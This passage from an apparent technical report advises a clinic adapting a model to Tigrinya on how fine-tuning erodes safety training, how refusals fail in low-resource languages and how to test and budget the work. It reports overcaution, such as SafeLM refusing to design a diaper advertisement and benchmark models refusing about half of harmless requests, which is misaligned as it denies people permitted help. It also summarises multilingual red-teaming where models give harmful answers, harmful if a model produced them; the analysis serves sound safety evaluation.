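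There is little evidence on how continual pre-training affects safety training. The two telecom-text models above had violation rates near 78%, but both started from base models, and their later instruction tuning included no safety examples. These rates therefore reflect a lack of safety training rather than its loss through adaptation.

In the closest test, *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The share of the model's output that was toxic rose from 0.22% to 5.74% for Chinese prompts, but only from 0.03% to 0.05% for English prompts. The model's truthfulness score in English fell from 44.6 to 40.2.

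The rise in toxicity on Chinese prompts is hard to interpret, because the original model answered 99% of them in English. After adaptation, it answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. One LoRA version answered in Chinese just 29% of the time and produced only 0.79% toxic text. Another, with a learning rate ten times higher, answered in Chinese 91% of the time and produced 7.97% toxic text. So the models may have lost some of their safety training, or they may have started writing in a language that training had never covered well.

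Li and Lee measured toxic language rather than refusals. The Basque study counted refusals in models adapted from an instruction-tuned model, but it trained them on text and instructions together and used only 25 harmful prompts. Neither study shows how much training on a few billion tokens of Tigrinya would weaken refusals in a current model, so the clinic would have to measure this itself.

### Refusals after preference optimisation

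Developers use preference optimisation to teach refusals, but it can weaken them instead. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), DPO training intended to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. When a preference pair contrasts two similar refusals, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower that of the chosen one. DPO's loss allows this as long as the gap between them grows, and the lost probability can go to harmful answers. Removing pairs whose answers the model represents in similar ways largely prevented the drop in refusals.

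Training on general preference data can also weaken safety training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained several copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pre-training. All copies then got the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. Before DPO, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the copy that had finished on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had finished on safety text, such as critiques of unsafe drafts. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced the same pattern.

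Safety text didn't protect the model when it came earlier in pre-training. General writing about norms and how AI models should behave also gave little or no protection, much as documents about values held up poorly in the stress tests of alignment midtraining. The benefit shrank almost to nothing when the amount of safety text was very small relative to all the text before it. A clinic that starts from a model already trained on trillions of tokens is therefore unlikely to gain much from adding a small amount of safety text at the end.

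### Protecting refusals through several rounds of training

An adapted model is usually adapted again. The clinic might add medicine this year and benefits law the next. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested such a sequence by tuning Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA on 5,000 examples from each field in turn. Before tuning, the model had a composite safety score of 91.4.

| Training | After medicine | After law | After code | After finance | After science |
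|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The losses added up whichever field came first. In all six orders of medicine, law and code, LoRA alone ended between 40.5 and 44.9.

SafeAnchor tries to find the directions of weight change that affect safety and keep later training away from them. It first computes gradients on 500 examples, some with harmful requests and refusals, others with harmless requests and helpful answers. Directions in which these gradients are large are ones where a small change would alter the model's safety behaviour most. On average, about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the variation. During training on a new field, SafeAnchor then removes the part of each update that lies along those directions:

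g̃ = g − V Vᵀ g

Here g is the gradient for the new task, the columns of V are the safety directions, and V Vᵀ g is the part of g that lies along them. If the model had only two weights and the safety direction lay along the first, removing that part would turn an update of (3, 4) into (0, 4), and the model would still learn from the second component.

Strict removal kept the safety score at 79.6 after three fields but lowered the average score on the new tasks from 62.7 to 58.3. Letting part of the blocked update through in layers that matter less for safety raised the safety score to 82.4 and the new-task score to 60.8. The rest of the gain came from a penalty for changing the model's output on safety examples and a check after each field, which triggers a short repair if refusals have dropped too far. The full method scored 61.4 on the new tasks and took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary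 LoRA.

Strict removal hurts performance on the new task, which shows that the safety directions overlap with what the model needs for that task. Paramkusham cites research finding that the two can't be cleanly separated. SafeAnchor evidently works despite some overlap, but its tests cover only Llama 2 and Mistral 7B Instruct, both from 2023.

SafeAnchor's absolute scores should also be read with caution. The composite is the average of the refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a bias score, so a score of 85.2 doesn't mean that the model refuses 85% of harmful requests. To reach 91.4, the original Llama would have to score at least 74.2 for truthfulness, even with perfect refusals and no bias. Li and Lee measured 44.6 for the same model on the same truthfulness test, though the two projects may have scored it differently. The Mistral model's starting score of 88.7 is also puzzling, because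 *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that version 0.3 of that model complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. SafeAnchor may have used another version.

The composite score may also explain why mixing in safety data looks so much less effective here than in the telecom study. Refusal examples can restore refusals, but there is no obvious reason they would restore truthfulness or reduce bias. For a clinic planning one round of training, a small set of well-chosen refusal examples is still the simplest protection to try.

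### Teaching safety during pre-training

If safety training is fragile because it comes late, teaching safety earlier might make it last. Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for risk, added context and warnings to moderately unsafe pages by rewriting them, and turned the worst pages into moral lessons or dialogues in which someone refuses a request. All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and afterwards answered almost no harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared only after further tuning on school mathematics.

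| Pre-training text | Violation rate after mathematics tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags on unsafe passages | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned to recognise unsafe material. This agrees with Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples to pre-training works better than removing bad ones. After training, a search procedure can also use the warning tags by dropping continuations that are likely to lead to one.

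A year later, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, repeated the main comparison. After they tuned the models on mathematics, SafeLM, the safety-pretrained model, answered 0.8% of harmful requests, while an ordinary model of the same size with the usual safety training answered 14.2%. SafeLM was still safer, but it averaged 27.4% on four general tests, compared with 48.0% for the ordinary model, a drawback that Maini and colleagues hadn't found. On one of the tests, a four-option exam, it scored 26.6%, barely better than guessing. A model that weak may also be bad at giving harmful help, so its low rate of harmful answers could overstate the effect of its safety training.

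Shang and colleagues' main experiment partly answers that doubt. They used on-policy distillation, as Thinking Machines did to restore forgotten skills, but with prompts about safety, SafeLM as the teacher and ordinary base models as the students. Ordinary instruction examples make up 30% of the training objective and preserve the students' general ability. The table gives violation rates before and after mathematics tuning.

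| Student | Usual safety training | Safety transferred from SafeLM | General ability, usual / transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.6% → 14.2% | 0.2% → 5.2% | 48.0% / 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6% → 18.7% | 1.7% → 11.6% | 51.3% / 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% → 16.7% | 0.4% → 11.9% | 52.1% / 54.5% |

The students lost less of their safety training while keeping their general ability, so weakness can't explain the whole effect. But the benefit was much smaller for the two Llama models, which use a different tokenizer from SafeLM. The team had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. When the team paired tokens by position instead, the 3-billion-parameter model ended at 23.6%, worse than with the usual safety training. Training SmolLM2 on replies written by SafeLM, rather than on its own replies, didn't help either.

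The study used only one teacher, because few safety-pretrained models exist. The protection also disappeared when the later training data contained a lot of harmful material. The more basic problem for the clinic is that all the language-model students started as base models. Nobody has shown that the method adds anything to a finished instruction-tuned model, which the Basque results suggest is the better starting point.

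### Refusing legitimate questions

A nurse treating a toddler who has swallowed iron tablets may need to know how many would poison the child, and a lawyer defending someone accused of fraud may need to know how the fraud worked. A model that refuses these questions fails the people it was adapted for, and strengthening its safety training can make such refusals more common.

Training a model to refuse a harmful request also makes it more likely to refuse requests that it represents in a similar way, and the effect partly extends to ordinary requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that the probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of safety training.

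It is unclear whether safety pre-training avoids excessive refusals. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests about controversial subjects and found no extra refusals, though they acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness elsewhere. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found little effect on ordinary requests. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes SafeLM refusing to design a diaper advertisement on the grounds that it wouldn't help with children's products, a restriction that would make it hardly usable in a children's clinic.

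An over-cautious model may well have the knowledge to answer the questions it refuses. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested OLMo 32B at different stages of its training on cultural questions of varying sensitivity. The model refused more questions as safety training progressed, but the answers it did give were no less accurate. The clinic can't fix this kind of failure by training the model on more medical text.

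Little is known about how often adapted models refuse real questions from nurses or lawyers, because these tests used everyday, controversial or cultural prompts. Losing some refusals might even help professionals if the model lost only the unnecessary ones, but none of the experiments on harmless tuning shows that the loss is this selective. Repairing refusals risks making the model refuse too often. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, the safety examples made the model safer but also less compliant in general.

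The clinic could therefore write its safety examples in pairs. One example would be the nurse's question about iron tablets with a proper answer, and the other would be a request from someone who clearly intends harm, with a refusal. The clinic also needs two lists of test questions that it never trains on, one of harmful requests and one of legitimate questions that sound harmful. It should run both lists before and after every round of training and have a person read the replies, since a program that searches for "I can't" may miss a refusal if the apostrophe is typed differently.

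## Whether safety training reaches the people a model is adapted for

An adapted model can fail to refuse a harmful request for two reasons. Further training may have removed the refusal, which can happen even when the training examples are harmless. Or the model may never have refused that request in the user's language, because its safety training was mainly in English. Preserving the model's existing refusals during further training helps only in the first case.

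To find out whether adaptation removed the model's refusals or the model never had them in Tigrinya, the clinic can give the original and adapted models the same harmful requests in English and Tigrinya. If only the original refuses in Tigrinya, adaptation removed the refusal. If the original understands the request and answers it, it lacked the refusal from the start, and the clinic has to teach it. If the original replies with nonsense, as Llama sometimes did in Basque, the lack of a harmful answer is little evidence of how well its safety training works.

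### Translated safety training in ten languages

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of missing refusals. They machine-translated harmful English requests into other languages, translated the answers back, and used GPT-4 to sort them into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. At most 2% of GPT-4's own relevant answers were harmful in nine high-resource languages (those with plenty of available text), such as French and Chinese. The figure was between 25% and 38% in nine low-resource languages, such as Hausa and Igbo.

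The team then tried to close the gap by training Llama 2 7B on a translated set of safety examples and preferences. The table shows the average share of harmful answers, again excluding irrelevant answers.

| Training | Five high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Instruction tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Instruction tuning, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
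| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Instruction tuning cut the share of harmful answers by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages and about 10 in low-resource ones. RLHF undid part of this gain, leaving the model only 11 and 2 points better than the base model, respectively. The reward model may be the reason, since in the low-resource languages it picked the better of two answers 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. Results also varied widely by language. Instruction tuning lowered the harmful share from 89% to 69% in Hausa, but only from 74% to 73% in Kamba, a Kenyan language.

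Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pre-training, which they argue included too little text in low-resource languages for the model to learn much from safety examples written in them. The base model was almost equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages, and the gap appeared during tuning even though the team had translated the same examples into every language. Training on Kamba examples alone didn't help in the low-resource languages either.

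That may well be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The languages had equal amounts of tuning data, but the quality may have differed, since the translations into Kamba were probably worse than those into French. The team's direct test of pre-training used ALMA, a version of Llama 2 trained on more multilingual text. After the same instruction tuning, ALMA's rate of harmful answers was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both groups, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. According to *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023), which introduced ALMA, the added raw text was in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English. None of these was among the five low-resource languages, so the test couldn't show what more text in those languages would do.

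Excluding irrelevant answers also affects the results a great deal, because most answers in low-resource languages were irrelevant. When all requests are counted, about 20% in those languages got a harmful answer, both before and after instruction tuning. For Meta's chat version, the share was about 21%, compared with 32% in high-resource languages. The gap reverses because the chat model so often failed to follow requests in low-resource languages. Hausa speakers would have received fewer harmful answers, but also very few useful ones.

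### Local text from Singapore

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) got much better results with Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore that mixes English with elements of Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They used posts from Singaporean forums instead of translations. Their starting model, SEA-Lion, was a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages and had little safety training.

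The team turned the posts into 25,000 training prompts, half safe and half unsafe. For the unsafe prompts, GPT-4o wrote refusals with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms, and SEA-Lion's original answers served as the bad examples. For the safe prompts, SEA-Lion's original answers served as the good examples.

The study compared instruction tuning and DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs. Leaving out the weights for the two kinds of answer, its loss is

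L = 1 − σ(β · (r − z)) for a good answer

L = 1 − σ(β · (z − r)) for a bad answer

Here r is the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model, and z measures how far the model has drifted overall. The loss falls as r rises relative to z for good answers and drops relative to z for bad ones. At the clinic, a nurse could therefore mark each reply with a tick or a cross, without needing a second reply for comparison.

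| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Instruction tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Instruction tuning, then KTO without safe prompts | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

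Instruction tuning alone produced most of the reduction in toxicity. The recommended method lowered toxicity from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%, although the paper's summary reports 99%.

DPO made the model refuse more than two thirds of the safe prompts. Only the unsafe prompts had pairs of answers, and the better answer was always a refusal, so the model could keep lowering its loss by refusing everything. KTO had a similar problem when the team left out the safe prompts. The data was therefore the main cause, and a developer using DPO could probably avoid the problem by adding pairs in which a helpful answer is rated above a needless refusal.

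These results don't refute the pre-training explanation. Singlish is close enough to English that the model could already read much of it, whereas Llama 2 couldn't read much Kamba. Authentic text may have helped too, but Lim and colleagues didn't train a version on translated text for comparison. They also relied on automatic classifiers to score the answers, and mostly measured toxic language rather than instructions for crimes.

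### Newer models in African languages

Published tests from 2026 show that the gap persists, though its size varies widely between models. In *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark for West African languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. But there were only 14 requests per language, and the English ones were blunt while the others were often disguised as folklore or historical drama. The scoring program also searched for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer. The test found some real failures, but its percentages can't separate the effect of language from that of disguise.

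*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test in ten African languages, including Amharic, which is related to Tigrinya. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers labelled the requests and corrected the machine translations. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored each tested model on how safely it handled both kinds of request and how good its language was.

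| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

The top commercial model had almost closed the gap, but the small open models that a clinic could run on its own computers had not. The judge comes from the same company as the top model, which may have raised that model's score. Still, native speakers of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with 87% to 96% of the judge's labels.

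Low scores in the African languages often came from replies too garbled or incomplete to help anyone. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and don't count it as safe behaviour.

AfriqueQwen belongs to a family of models that *AfriqueLLM* (2026) built by continual pre-training on African languages, although *AfriGuard* tested a later release. In its tests, AfriqueQwen scored about 15 points higher than Qwen3.5 4B in the African languages and 8 points lower in English. This is consistent with adaptation extending safe behaviour to new languages while eroding some of it in English, but the two models may also differ in their instruction tuning.

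The team then tuned AfriqueQwen on requests paired with suitable answers or refusals, in English and the African languages. Its safety score rose from 50.5 to 73.9 in the African languages and from 70.5 to 83.0 in English. So instruction tuning can teach many of the missing refusals, at least to a model already trained on a good deal of text in those languages. However, the training and test requests came from the same process, which favours the tuned model. Its score for cultural understanding also fell from 58.2 to 47.8, perhaps because a standard refusal can be safe without showing any grasp of the situation.

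### Children who don't say they are children

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to spot harmful intentions. But children and patients usually ask in good faith, so the risk comes from the answer they receive. For example, a nine-year-old who asks how babies are made needs an answer, but one suited to a child.

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models on 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, based on online posts by parents, teachers and carers. A child psychologist reviewed the scenarios and scoring criteria. Each question came in three forms. The first gave no sign of a child, the second implied one (for instance by mentioning a school friend), and the third stated the age range in the model's standing instructions. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on criteria such as simple language, emotional support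 and sensible limits.

When prompts gave no sign of a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Implying a child raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by another 0.78, with the best model reaching 4.98. Since the models were the same each time, much of the difference must come from recognising that a child is involved. The low scores without any sign of a child are partly unavoidable, because a good answer for an unknown adult will often be a bad one for a child. A clinic that knows a patient's age can put it in the prompt, which needs no training.

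Knowing that a child is asking isn't enough to determine the right answer. When the questions gave no sign of a child, 83.8% of answers about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance, although an adult in distress needs guidance too. Of 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, nearly a quarter told the child to go to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 30.8% clearly recommended an adult outside the situation. A model trained only to say "talk to a trusted adult" could easily make this error of judgement.

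Factual errors were concentrated in questions about physical health, where the model may lack knowledge. Small models also did worse in Urdu than in English, so a child who writes in a smaller language may face both problems. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) likewise found that models behaved less safely with younger users, but it used software to simulate those users. Neither study tested the answers with real children.

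Training on children's writing, as in KidLM, mainly teaches a model to write like a child, so the clinic needs example answers from people who work with children. These examples should include the same question asked by an adult and by a child, so that the model learns to adapt its answer to the person asking.

### Patients who ask a reasonable question

A patient's safety depends more on facts. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a case in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. More refusal examples would do little to fix this, because the model lacked the information that the products were dangerous. It would need that information from retrieval or from training on local text.

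In other cases the model can produce the relevant facts but doesn't account for the patient's situation. A question about taking tablets on an empty stomach may come from someone who is fasting, and a question about a dose may concern a baby. Even with that context, the model still has to select between a clarifying question, advice and a referral to hospital.

| What the model needs | For a child | For a patient | How to supply it |
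|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Correct facts about the body | Which local remedies are poisonous | Retrieval or training on local text |
| Recognition | That the writer is about nine | That she is fasting, or asking for a baby | Details in the prompt; examples with and without such clues |
| Judgement | Which adult is safe to tell | When to ask, advise or send for help | Example answers from professionals, then their preferences or rubrics |

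Training on German medical text seldom improved Doll and colleagues' models on HealthBench, so text alone probably doesn't teach the judgement it tests. HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics could serve as rewards in training, provided the clinic keeps separate ones for testing. A general rubric still needs local additions, since a doctor elsewhere may not think to reward a model for asking about fasting.

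### Testing with the people who will use the model

The clinic's test should begin with requests written in Tigrinya by people who speak it. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that translated English tests miss harms rooted in local culture. Translation can also leave traces that affect the result. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes of two open models in ten languages, in which some translated prompts still contained English names. The team recommends adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them word for word. The clinic could then translate its Tigrinya requests into English, keeping the same framing, to get the fair comparison that Faruna's test lacked.

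Speakers of the language should also judge the answers, recording both whether the model understood the request and whether the reply is harmful. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) did this for six older models in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. Only 1% of Qwen3 32B's answers in Yoruba were harmful, but it had understood just 8% of the requests. In Nigerian Pidgin it understood 87%, and 28% of its answers were harmful. GPT-4o mini understood 72% of the Yoruba requests, refused almost none and gave harmful answers to 41%, more than twice its rate in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% and gave harmful answers to 6%, so better comprehension doesn't have to make a model less safe.

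Two people should mark each answer independently. Anyanwu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of answers on which the two judges agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two nurses each mark 10 of 100 replies as harmful and agree on 90 replies. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Although the nurses agree on 90% of replies, their kappa is below the 0.60 that the study required, so they would need to discuss their disagreements and write clearer rules.

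A language model can mark some of the answers if people check a sample, but the clinic has to choose the model carefully. When Azime and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5 as a judge, 71% of its judgements on harmful requests in African languages failed or were blocked, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Searching for set phrases to detect refusals is riskier still. Vij and colleagues note that models avoid blunt refusals in languages such as Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would seem rude. In several other languages, including Kiswahili, models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The institutes therefore scored whether an answer was acceptable separately from whether it was a refusal, and a human verdict overrode the model's.

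The clinic should list as many harmless requests as harmful ones. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of the harmless requests, apparently because individual words sounded dangerous. They refused about as often in English as in African languages, but gave more off-topic replies in the African languages. The clinic should therefore count five outcomes: useful answers, proper refusals, harmful answers, needless refusals and off-topic replies.

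A small test can miss a serious problem. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. When a test of n requests finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 4% for 75 requests, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 requests with no failures.

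Marking answers is also a limited role if somebody else has already decided what to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya's staff marked the Kiswahili answers in the joint test and wrote the analysis of them, but didn't choose the models or define the measures. The clinic could instead start by asking patients and parents what they would consider a harmful answer. A paediatric nurse or child psychologist can write the children's questions, so no child has to read the model's worst replies.

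## Data and cost of each method

The clinic will probably run short of Tigrinya text and nurses' time long before it runs short of computing power. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a few billion tokens now costs a few hundred dollars, but collecting that much text, or thousands of expert judgements, can take months.

### How much data projects use

| Data | Amounts in earlier projects | What a clinic or small community could supply |
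|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 30 million tokens (Québec French), 3.5 billion (Basque), 9.5 billion (German medicine), 140 billion (Slovene) | A few million tokens of its own; more from publishers and the web |
| Requests with answers | 1,000 (LIMA), 10,000 (operations research), 200,000 (Slovene), 1 million (Basque) | Hundreds, perhaps a few thousand |
| Preference judgements | 25,000 marked prompts (Singlish), 61,000 translated pairs (Basque) | Hundreds from patients; thousands with a public campaign |
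| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,000 (InstructGPT) | Thousands, if a program or rubric can score the answers |

The larger sets of answers and preferences mostly came from language models or machine translation. Companies with structured records can also produce examples in bulk. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, advertises a project in which the energy company Exowatt tuned a Qwen model on 86,000 examples. Nurses can't write that many, but the experiments with 1,000 examples suggest they don't need to.

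Raw text is the hardest kind of data to supply. Matching the 3.5 billion tokens in the Basque collection would take more than 4 million leaflets of 800 tokens each. A hospital with 100,000 patient notes of 500 tokens each has 50 million tokens, about 1.4% of that collection. For the German medical project, Doll and colleagues avoided patient records and used 7.3 million documents filtered from a public collection of web pages. For Tigrinya, the clinic would need newspapers, broadcasters and publishers to share their archives.

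Judgements are easier for a community to collect. The Basque arena, for example, gathered nearly 13,000 comparisons. Prompts for reinforcement learning take the least work to write because they need no answers, but somebody has to build a reliable way to score the replies.

### Privacy and consent

Patient notes are the riskiest training text. A language model can memorise passages and repeat them to other users, especially those that occur many times in the data. Removing names isn't always enough, because in a small community a rare illness and a village name may identify a patient. The clinic could reasonably leave patient notes out.

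People who wrote public forum posts about their illnesses probably didn't expect anyone to train a model on those posts, and a newspaper may hold the copyright in its articles. The clinic should ask publishers for permission to use their articles, and forum moderators and members for permission to use the posts.

When nurses write example answers, they can invent the questions or change the details of real ones. If they use real messages, each patient should know that the message may become training data. Preference judgements can also be sensitive. A patient who prefers the reply about taking tablets during a fast may reveal her religion and her illness. Methods that train a separate reward model for each group often need to record each person's group. The clinic can store the judgements under a code instead of a name, and collect only the group information it will use.

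Patients may later withdraw their consent. Their messages can easily be deleted from the training file, but the effect on the model's weights is hard to isolate, so the safest remedy is to retrain from a version of the model that was never trained on those messages. Retraining on a few hundred examples takes minutes. Repeating a long run on raw text may cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, which is another reason to keep personal data out of that stage.

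### Working out the computing cost

Training a model on text takes roughly

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each parameter, the model needs about two operations to process a token and about four more to work out how the weights should change. LoRA saves some of this work.

In a well-run job, an Nvidia H100, a common chip for training, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 3.5 billion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^9) = 1.68 × 10^20 operations. This would take about 117 hours on one chip, or about 15 hours on eight.

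Doll and colleagues' records support the assumed speed. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took 4.0 × 10^20 operations and 251 chip-hours, or 4.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. The 0.5-billion-parameter version ran at less than half that speed. An 8-billion-parameter model on a different chip, AMD's MI250X, needed about 1,960 chip-hours for nearly the same number of operations. Because speeds vary this much, a clinic that is offered free time on a university's computers should run a short test before it plans a schedule.

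Rental prices vary almost as much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for actual rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. AWS charged $5.97 for capacity booked in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Prices also change quickly. Jeong (2026) reported on the Korean site iNews24 that they rose 22% in the month to 7 September.

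| Training run | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, 300 answers of 500 tokens, two passes | 0.3 million | 0.01 | $0.03 | $0.06 |
| 8B model, a million examples of 500 tokens | 500 million | 17 | $46 | $100 |
| 8B model, raw text | 3.5 billion | 117 | $320 | $697 |
| 70B model, raw text | 100 billion | 29,000 | $80,000 | $174,000 |

The first row leaves out the time to load the model, which would probably be longer than the training time. All the rows assume a single successful run, but in practice developers try several settings. *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, for example, searched over three learning rates and three warm-up lengths. Nine runs on 3.5 billion tokens would cost about $2,900 at the lower price, which still excludes engineers' pay and the work of collecting and cleaning the text.

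Smaller models improve more per unit of compute. In the German study, the smallest Qwen2.5 gained about 63 percentage points in preference over its starting version per 10^20 operations, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained about 5. But the larger model's whole run would cost only about $690 at October's rental price. For a single clinic, answer quality and the daily cost of running the model should matter more than training efficiency.

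### Why reinforcement learning costs more per example

In instruction tuning, the model processes one existing answer for each request, while in reinforcement learning it must first write several. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a grader that scores every candidate answer, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025) describes learning from several responses to the same prompt.

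RLHF takes about 16 times as much compute per prompt as instruction tuning if the model writes eight answers to each prompt, each as long as the one example answer used in instruction tuning. For each token, RLHF takes about 12 operations per model parameter: two to write the answer, two to score it with a reward model of the same size, two to compare it with a frozen copy of the starting model, and six to train on it. Instruction tuning takes only the six for training.

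The real difference is larger, because the model generates tokens one at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle. If generation runs at a tenth of the normal speed, 10,000 prompts take about 6.7 chip-hours, compared with ten minutes for instruction tuning on 10,000 example answers.

At $2.74 an hour, those 6.7 hours still cost only about $18. The cost would be at least 20 times higher if the model reasoned at length and produced answers of 10,000 tokens, and difficult tasks may also need many passes through the prompts. Checking answers with a program instead of a reward model saves some computation, but using a large commercial model as the grader can add a lot to the cost.

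Commercial prices reflect this difference. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists $25 per million training tokens for instruction tuning of GPT-4.1, so two passes through the clinic's 300 answers would cost $7.50. Reinforcement learning on o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, costs $100 per hour of training, and OpenAI charges separately for a grading model's tokens.

DPO is much cheaper. It runs two existing answers per question through both the model being trained and its frozen copy, but doesn't generate any new ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 pairs of 500-token answers would take about 27 minutes on one chip and cost a little over a dollar.

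### Paying for people's time

People would take far longer to make those 10,000 comparisons. At five minutes each, they come to 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one nurse. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is $25,000. Having a second person judge every pair would double the cost. Specialist doctors or lawyers would cost several times as much.

For the same $25,000, the clinic could train its 8-billion-parameter model on about 270 billion tokens, far more Tigrinya text than it could find. Expert judgement can therefore cost much more than computing for small models. For larger models, computing can cost more, since the 70-billion-parameter run in the table costs $80,000 even at the lower price.

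Deciding which of two replies is clearer may take less than five minutes, while checking a treatment plan may take longer. Timing a few dozen comparisons first would help the clinic set a budget. Ranking several answers to the same question at once can also reduce reading time, but the resulting pairs carry less information than the same number of comparisons on different questions.

Writing example answers is cheaper for a small project. If each takes ten minutes, 300 answers take 50 hours and cost $1,500 at the same wage. Checking drafts from a model could be faster if nurses don't have to rewrite most of them.

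A language model can replace many of the paid judges, and AWS sells reinforcement learning that uses feedback from a model. The German medical results are a reason not to rely on this feedback alone, because the judge's preferences stabilized before the models' factual knowledge did. The clinic could use a model to compare wording and save nurses' time for questions where a mistake could harm someone.

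### When earlier training saves money

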